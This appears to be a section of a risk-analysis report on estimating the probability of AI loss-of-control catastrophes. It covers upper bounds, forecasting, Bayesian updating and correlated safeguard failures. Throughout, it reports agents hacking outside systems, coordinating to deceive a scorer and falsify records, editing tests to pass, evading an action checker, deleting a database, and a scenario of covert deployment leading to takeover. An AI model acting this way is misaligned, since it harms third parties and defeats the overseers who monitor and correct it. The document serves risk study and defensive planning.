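A fair estimate is about 25%, with a range from 3% to 75%, and it would be lower if incidents come in clusters. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the monitors. A published log of what the monitors blocked and missed would narrow the range more than a better count of past incidents would.

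### When nothing has happened yet

METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Finding no cases can put an upper limit on the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

Suppose each of *n* independent runs has the same chance *p* of an incident. The chance that none of them has one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* still reasonably compatible with a clean record makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, this *p* is close to 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean runs, one could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300.

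METR's statement didn't include the number of runs, so nobody can calculate a limit from it. The limit also depends on the quality of the search, and doubles to 6/*n* if a scan would detect only half of all incidents. Because 3/*n* is an upper limit, using it as a best estimate would usually overstate the risk.

The calculation assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, which is a poor assumption when the next system is more capable. If earlier models never broke into a guarded system because they lacked the skills, we could learn nothing from a million clean runs about a model that has them. A change in training can also make the old record irrelevant. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face and made the break-ins easy, so that the test measured willingness rather than skill. Eight ordinary Claude models, including Opus 4.8, never carried out the attack.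 A variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. A limit of 3/*n* calculated from the ordinary version's runs would have been correct for that version but wrong for the variant.

### Why attackers differ from faulty parts

Safety engineers developed much of this arithmetic for equipment. A pump wears out whether or not anyone benefits, and its failure isn't timed to coincide with repairs to the backup pump. If two pumps fail independently, each on 1% of days, both fail on one day in 10,000.

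An intruder looks for a weak point and uses it. Imagine a street with 1,000 doors, each with an independent 0.1% chance of having been left unlocked. A person who tries one door at random gets in 0.1% of the time, while a person who can try them all gets in 63% of the time, even though the average door is equally secure in both cases.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, the internal research model couldn't reach its assigned target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and eventually found a company with basic weaknesses. Even if only one target in 1,000 had been that weak, a search of 9,000 would have had a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one. When an agent is free to choose its target, its chance of breaking in depends on the security of the weakest system it can reach.

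Attackers also change their methods when defences improve, so blocking one way into a company may only move them to another. Mechanical failures are different, because replacing a faulty type of valve removes the failures it caused. In Mandiant's cases, for example, deceptive phone calls became the second most common way in while deceptive emails declined. Someone who subtracts the breaches that used a blocked route from last year's total, and assumes the other routes will be used as often as before, will probably get too low a figure.

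However, searching takes time, and each failed attempt may alert someone. Anthropic calculated that auto mode, the checking system in its coding agent, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident in which it published harmful code. If each check failed independently at that rate, at least one of ten harmful attempts would get through 98% of the time. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block, but it made only simple changes and the checker blocked it again. Auto mode also asks the user what to do after three denials in a row, so Anthropic expects that it would have stopped the attack. An estimate should therefore include how many attempts an agent can make before somebody acts, since a safeguard can treat repeated failures as a warning.

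### Estimates without a count

A test score can seem like a convenient substitute for the probability of a step that has never happened. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* combines results from 29 tasks into a single score by multiplying factors for motive, capability and evasion of monitoring. Across 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models completed a risky goal unnoticed in simulations. The correlation was 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios.

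The score is useful for deciding which of two models needs closer watching. It doesn't give the probability of a real loss of control, because a correlation would stay the same if every failure rate were a thousand times smaller. The simulations also used GPT-4.1 as the monitor and tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

The remaining option is to ask experts. In structured expert elicitation, an organiser gives several experts the same precisely worded question and privately asks each for a low, a high and a best estimate. The experts then see one another's answers and reasons, usually without names, and can revise their own answers before the organiser combines them. Some organisers first test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

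The method used to combine experts' answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. If three experts answer 1%, 10% and 40%, the average is 17% and the median is 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives about 8%. An organiser should choose the method before seeing the answers.

People asked for probabilities tend to stay close to the first number they hear, and they give too much weight to vivid recent events. A survey about rogue AI in the week after the Hugging Face attack would probably have produced higher estimates than one conducted a month before it. The choice of experts also biases the results, because most people who study AI catastrophe for a living were already worried about it.

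Experts also tend to be overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked people various questions about AI and had them give ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. When he asked how an AI system would rank in a programming contest, their ranges were so narrow that no outcome could have made more than half of them correct. They could have guaranteed being right by answering "between 0% and 100%". It is usually sensible to widen an expert's 90% range for a step that nobody has observed.

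Forecasters can still disagree widely after long discussion. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, deliberated in four stages. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Averaging the two groups would hide this eightfold disagreement, so it is better to report both medians.

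### How good the forecasts have been

The superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to doubt the lower figure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

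The largest forecasting error was about famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results and found the median forecast close on most tests. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills relevant to escaping oversight. Forecasters underestimated that result by 20 percentage points.

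One mistaken assumption can make a dozen forecasts too low, so these misses don't count as many separate pieces of evidence. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He corrected this by the end of 2025 and his predictions improved, so further correcting the forecasts of someone who has already adjusted them could overshoot.

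The forecasting record also applies more directly to some steps than to others. Forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but most of them rightly expected that it would not have had large effects on economic output or employment by now. Old expert estimates of the chance that an agent can break into a guarded system should go up, because that step depends on ability. But the underestimates of AI's mathematical ability are weak evidence about whether a utility will let an agent operate its switches, which depends on managers, regulators and cost.

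Even good forecasters have little on which to base an estimate for the hardest steps. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the chance that more powerful AI systems would work against human control. She thinks it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk even over a few months, because AI that speeds up AI research could suddenly produce much more powerful systems. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the evidence behind their conclusions so that other scientists can judge it.

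### How far an incident should move an estimate

The standard way to update a claim's probability after new evidence is to convert the probability to odds, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9, and multiply the odds by the *likelihood ratio* to get the new odds. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose that before the attack on Hugging Face, an estimator gave a 10% probability to the claim that AI agents will secretly set up their own operation inside an AI company by the end of 2027. She now estimates how likely such an attack was by the summer of 2026 if the claim is true, and how likely it was if the claim is false. If her estimates are 60% and 20%, their ratio is 3, so the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9 and the probability rises to 25%. If they are 60% and 50%, the probability rises only to about 12%. Raising it from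 10% to 50% would take a ratio of 9.

One reason to choose a low ratio is that an attack was fairly likely whether or not agents are on their way to something worse. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given them some tasks that were probably impossible and left out most of the usual safeguards. The journalist Higgins (2026) goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators panicked because they were too ready to accept the industry's accounts of how powerful its agents are. Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out but not why hundreds of them worked together to deceive a scorer, so Higgins' argument is a reason to lower the ratio, though not all the way to 1.

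Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, was much more alarmed. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), her personal post of 28 August, lists five things she was wrong about at the start of the investigation, including the number of agents involved, their efforts to falsify records and their willingness to fail their own tasks to help the group. These surprises justify a higher ratio for claims that agents will cooperate against the rules, but they have much less bearing on whether engineers could restore a power grid. The incident therefore needs a different ratio for each step, and several news stories about it still count as one piece of evidence.

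Cotra also wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the typical known case of six months earlier, in which a single agent changed a test to make it pass or opened a file of answers. She meant that the misbehaviour was larger in scale and that the agents cooperated more and were more ambitious and deceptive. Readers could easily misread her remark as saying that takeover was more than 50% likely, or about six months away.

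Two days later, she explained that she expects the most advanced agents will probably be *capable*, within six months, of starting a covert deployment inside an AI company and keeping it running. She finds it plausible that such a deployment could then grow into a takeover, though her six-month estimate covers only the ability to begin this process. The agents might recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while staff handed over more and more of the work. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

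The main objection to the "50% of the way" remark is that the fraction of a story that has already happened is not the probability that the rest will happen. Suppose the story has six stages and agents have completed three, so they are halfway. If each remaining stage has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 73%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 0.8%. The halfway point also depends on how the storyteller divides the stages, and the remaining ones may be harder because they involve people who have now been warned.

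Cotra's forecast about covert deployments is more useful to an estimator because it has a date, around the end of February 2027. It will still be hard to score, because agents could have the ability and never use it, and a company wouldn't have noticed a successful covert deployment. A company could test the ability in a contained copy of its own systems, with staff trying to find and remove the agents, and publish how often the staff succeeded.

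## Combining the steps into one estimate

A catastrophe requires all four steps of the chain: a harmful attempt, access, a failure to stop the agent in time, and a catastrophic and lasting effect. An estimator therefore multiplies their conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(access | attempt) × P(not stopped | attempt and access) × P(catastrophic and lasting | all three)

The vertical bar means "given". The access step needs a different rule, because either a security failure or a permission is enough:

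P(failure or permission) = P(failure) + P(permission) − P(both)

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both happen.

### Careless and careful organisations

The invented figures used earlier for the access step were 30% for a security failure and 40% for a permission. If the two are independent, the step has a 12% chance of holding in an argument that needs both and a 58% chance in an argument that needs either one. In practice they may not be independent, because a company that leaves passwords in text files may well also give its agents unrestricted permissions.

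Suppose that half of all organisations are careless and half are careful, and that the two kinds of failure are independent within each half:

| | Security fails | Permission granted | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless half | 50% | 70% | 35% | 85% |
| Careful half | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| All organisations | 30% | 40% | 18% | 52% |

The averages are still 30% and 40%, but the chance of both failures has risen from 12% to 18%, and the chance of at least one has fallen from 58% to 52%. The two failures now occur together more often in the same organisations, so more organisations have neither.

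This also changes the next step. Suppose careless organisations fail to stop a harmful attempt in time 60% of the time and careful ones 10%. The simple average of these failure rates is 35%, but 82% of the organisations where the agent has access are careless, so the probability that nobody stops the attempt in time, given access, is about 51%. The probability that the agent gets access and nobody stops it in time is then 26%. Multiplying 58% by 35% would give 20%.

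To complete the example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a harmful attempt, and a 1% chance that an attempt nobody stops becomes a lasting catastrophe. Combining all the steps gives one organisation about a 0.026% chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 3,800. With 1,000 such organisations acting independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 23%. If they all use the same model, and it attempts harm either everywhere or nowhere, the chance falls to about 9%, but several catastrophes could happen at once. An estimator can therefore infer little about the total risk from a small figure for one organisation until they have decided how many organisations there are and what they share.

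### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a test environment has a sandbox, a monitor and tight limits on credentials, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. But if a shared condition, such as a rushed launch, defeats all three in 5% of cases, they fail together about 50 times as often, even though each safeguard's overall failure rate can still be 10%.

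Adding a fourth safeguard that a rushed launch would also defeat leaves the figure at about 5%, while one that fails just as often but for unrelated reasons cuts it to 0.5%. It therefore helps to identify what could defeat a new safeguard before estimating how often it fails.

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem, which they call common-cause failure, since the 1970s. One of their tools is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. If two emergency generators each fail to start 1% of the time, a beta factor of 10% means both fail about once in 1,000 attempts, ten times as often as if they were independent. Engineers estimate the factor from the failure records of many plants, and they look for things the components share, such as a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a room. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami left only one emergency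 diesel generator working. It flooded some generators and disabled others by flooding the electrical equipment they needed.

In the invented test environment, the beta factor is 50%. AI companies don't have comparable failure records to estimate a real beta factor, but they can look for shared conditions in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the models in its four incidents ran without the cyber safeguards of its released models, as is standard for hacking tests. The decision to run such a test therefore removed the safeguards, supplied the instruction to attack, and put the model in the outside partner's environment, where someone had left the internet connection open. Multiplying separate rates for missing safeguards, attack instructions and open connections would make the combination look much less likely than it was.

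One safeguard can also depend on another, as OpenAI's monitoring depended on keeping its credentials away from the agents. An estimator who counts two safeguards as independent needs a reason to believe that defeating one gives an agent no advantage against the other.

### A simulation based on the Hugging Face attack

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) presents a five-stage numerical chain for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes its containment, obtains usable access, keeps that access long enough to act, and goes undetected.

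Ozer and colleagues used a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out what happens, and repeats this many times. The inputs include the agent's capability, the difficulty of its task and the strength of four controls: isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation. A formula for each stage calculates the probability that it occurs from the relevant inputs, and an incident occurs only if all five stages do. They simulated 100,000 runs under each of four settings.

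| Setting | Runs with an incident | Compared with weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 2.498% | 100% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.868% | 75% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.093% | 44% |
| All four controls strong ("layered") | 0.301% | 12% |

Putting the average inputs for weak controls into the formulas gives 36%, 53%, 46%, 32% and 75% for the five stages, and their product is 2.1%. The simulated rate is a little higher, partly because a capable agent does better at four of the stages at once.

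Ozer and colleagues then changed every coefficient in the formulas at random by up to 25%, up or down, 300 times. Layered controls had the lowest incident rate every time, 74% to 98% below the rate with weak controls. This shows that the ranking does not depend on the exact coefficients, but it does depend on the structure of the formulas, which the test did not change. Every control in the model makes at least one stage less likely, so making all four strong was almost bound to give the lowest rate. Monitoring has an advantage over isolation because it appears in two of the formulas and isolation appears in one.

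The simulation can't show how often such incidents really happen because, as its authors say, its inputs and coefficients are judgements. The 95% interval for weak controls, 2.40% to 2.60%, is narrow because it reflects only the random variation between simulated runs. For comparison, the authors cite a laboratory study in which models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%). That is about one-eighteenth of the weak-controls rate, but the two settings are so different that the comparison supports very little.

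The simulation also draws the strength of each control separately. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that in a real company one misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together. A rough correction using their results raises the layered rate from 0.30% to 0.41% if such a fault turns layered controls into weak ones in 5% of deployments, and to 0.74%, about two and a half times the published figure, if it does so in 20%. Layered controls would still be by far the best setting, so the advice to use them is more reliable than the 0.30% estimate.

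Simulation is also useful for combining ranges. For one utility facing a patient human attacker, the evidence on infrastructure suggested a 10% to 50% chance of a break-in over several years, a chance of around 50% that a break-in leads to disruption, and a 0.1% to 10% chance that disruption leads to lasting control. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.005% and multiplying the high ends gives 2.5%, but an estimator is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction on every step by chance. If the errors are independent and each range is a 90% interval, the combined 90% range is roughly 0.01% to 1.3%. This is only somewhat narrower than the range from multiplying the ends, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last step, so more research on break-ins would hardly change it.

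### When more steps make the answer too low

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. An even chance at each one gave Trump about a 2% chance of clearing them all. Trump won the nomination the next year. One result can't refute a 2% forecast, but the calculation was flawed from the start because it ignored what each success would reveal about the candidate.

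Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate, with a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle, and an 80% chance that he was a weaker one, with a 40% chance of clearing each. His chance of clearing the first hurdle would still be 50%, but his chance of clearing all six would be 11%. After he had cleared three, his chance of clearing the fourth would be 77%.

The *multiple-stage fallacy* is the mistake of reaching too low a probability by splitting a claim into many steps and giving each a probability that is too low or ignores the other steps. Soares (2021) worried in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from this fallacy. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%. Whatever the claim is about, this produces 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's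 estimate lies between the two.

Soares, who works at MIRI, also put his own numbers on Carlsmith's three-premise version:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build the dangerous kind of system | 65% | 85% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
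| The power-seeking systems that people deploy permanently disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% |

Soares and Carlsmith use the same three premises, so the number of steps can't explain the difference between their totals. The largest gap is in the third premise, where Soares's figure is nearly five times Carlsmith's, and much of that disagreement is about warnings. Soares thinks very few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he thinks a warning on that scale will probably never come. If one did, he expects people would waste it, as he thinks they wasted the warning from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replied that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international coordination, citing countries' strong reactions to nuclear accidents that did far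 less harm. But he was sympathetic to Soares's point about how few systems could do only a trillion dollars of damage, and was considering raising his probability of full disempowerment once that much damage had occurred.

Events in 2026 give some support to Carlsmith's view of warnings. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the part of training in which models practise tasks for reward, to improve safety after incidents that cost far less than a trillion dollars. A slowdown at two companies is much smaller than the worldwide response Carlsmith described.

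Carlsmith also defended splitting claims, because some require many things to go a certain way and leaving them whole hides how much they require. His example is the claim that on next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. If one underlying fact connects several steps, he recommends making that fact a separate premise, as the split into strong and weak candidates does in the Trump example.

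Soares recommends also breaking the opposite claim into steps. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Someone who gives these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. If the same person also accepts Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe, the two estimates add up to 27.5% instead of 100%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three conditions, which is a fair criticism of that list. The exercise is still a good test, because a large shortfall means that at least one of the two breakdowns is wrong.

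Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought the six premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular system is to disempower humanity, rather than the harder question of how likely people are to reach a stable situation in which no developer anywhere deploys such a system. The answers can be very different. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a situation matters, but thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

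Lifland's figures for the six premises multiply to 30%, and Soares's multiply to 69%. Splitting a claim into six parts may lower the estimate, but the result need not be low. Soares took the drop from his own 77% to 69% as a sign that he too had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

Critics might also say that Carlsmith's premises leave out too many routes, such as a system that breaks out before anyone deploys it. He doubted that the missing routes made up more than about half of the total risk. If he was right, including them would raise his estimate from 5% to roughly 10% at most, still far below 77%.

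### Adding too many routes

An estimator who is afraid of missing something can make the opposite mistake. Soares points out that an estimator who lists six ways a catastrophe can happen and gives each an even chance will get a total of 63 in 64, again regardless of the subject.

Suppose someone lists ten ways for an agent to get into a company and gives each a 10% chance. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%. But the list might include "finds a password in a file", "uses a key with excessive rights" and "logs in to a connected service", which could all describe the same event. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database did all three in one action. If all ten entries always happen together, the right total is 10%. The total can't be lower than the chance of the most likely route or higher than the sum of the chances of all the routes, so for this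 list it could be anything from 10% to 100%.

A practical remedy is to define the routes so that no event falls under two of them, for example by sorting cases by the first barrier the agent got past. The probabilities can then be added. A new route raises the total only if it describes events that the list did not already include, so when someone adds a route and the total rises, it is fair to ask for one example that the old list would have missed.

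### Why a low estimate expires

In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

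The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. The review agreed that the risk was low but criticized the argument for that conclusion, so citing it only as confirmation leaves out the criticism.

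Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that, if a model had a hidden misalignment affecting everything it did, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on the models' limited capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe covertly, a 10% chance that such a model is misaligned, and a 40% chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk is 0.08%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 2%, 25 times higher.

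Other things probably would change, since a more capable model is also better at hiding what it does and getting past safeguards. In Ozer and colleagues' formulas, raising capability from its average to its maximum, with layered controls and all other inputs at their averages, makes an incident about five times as likely. The coefficients are assumptions, but the formulas realistically treat capability as a common cause that weakens several safeguards at once.

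Anthropic's rating for this kind of risk rose from "very low" to "low" between its two reports of 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a series of small, regular increases would give little warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An estimate that depends on the models' limited capability and would once have held for a year might now hold for six months. It may also be harder to tell when the estimate is out of date, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,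 found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

An estimate can even be doubtful from the start. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after that date. A published estimate should therefore name the models it covers and the changes that would invalidate it. These would include a more capable model and wider permissions, because giving an existing model control of more systems can raise the risk without any new training.

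### Errors in the argument itself

All these calculations assume that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If a report calculates a one-in-a-billion risk, that figure is only the first factor, P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

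The assumed error rate is not excessive. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Journals retract papers only for serious and noticeable errors. Ord and colleagues also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying.

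"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument about AI might make a theoretical error by assuming that loss of control happens in distinct steps, an assumption Carlucci and colleagues doubt. It would make an error in the model if it left out the possibility that people grant the AI access. Checking the multiplication can reveal a calculation error, but not an error in the theory or the model.

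Ord and colleagues say that this correction matters mainly for very low probabilities and hardly changes an estimate near 10%. That is true when flaws are as rare as in their example, but arguments about AI are much less reliable than established physics, so the correction can matter at higher probabilities too. Suppose the reported risk is 0.1%, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk if it is. The reader's estimate should be about 1.1%, eleven times the reported one. The correction can also lower an estimate. If a reader starts from Soares's 77% and assumes the same 20% chance of a flaw, but a 10% risk if there is one, the estimate should fall to about 64%.

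A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance of error, as long as no single mistake could undermine both. Anthropic's report, for example, concludes that hidden and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and supports this with four narrower claims, each of which calls the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can together give strong support if they are largely independent. But the report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That could weaken several of the claims at once, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could look safe both in the current assessment and in past experience.

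Outside reviewers can also find flaws, but readers may have to trust them. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its assessment of AI-accelerated research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions may be justified, but they prevent readers from checking the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

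### Questions to ask about someone else's number

1. Which event, models and period does the number cover, and has a more capable model or a wider permission appeared since?
2. Which steps must all happen, and which are alternatives? In particular, does the argument treat security failure and human permission as two requirements when either would be enough?
3. Does each probability take the earlier steps into account? An author who has done this should be able to say how the later figures would differ otherwise.
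4. What single condition could defeat several of the safeguards at once, and how likely is it?
5. Does the total change much if someone merges two steps, or removes a route that overlaps with another?
6. Has the author also estimated the chance of a good outcome directly, and do the two figures add up to about 100%?
7. Which step accounts for most of the uncertainty, and does its figure come from a count of past events or from judgement?
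8. Can readers see the evidence, or only the conclusion?
9. How likely is the argument to be flawed, and how high would the risk be if it were?
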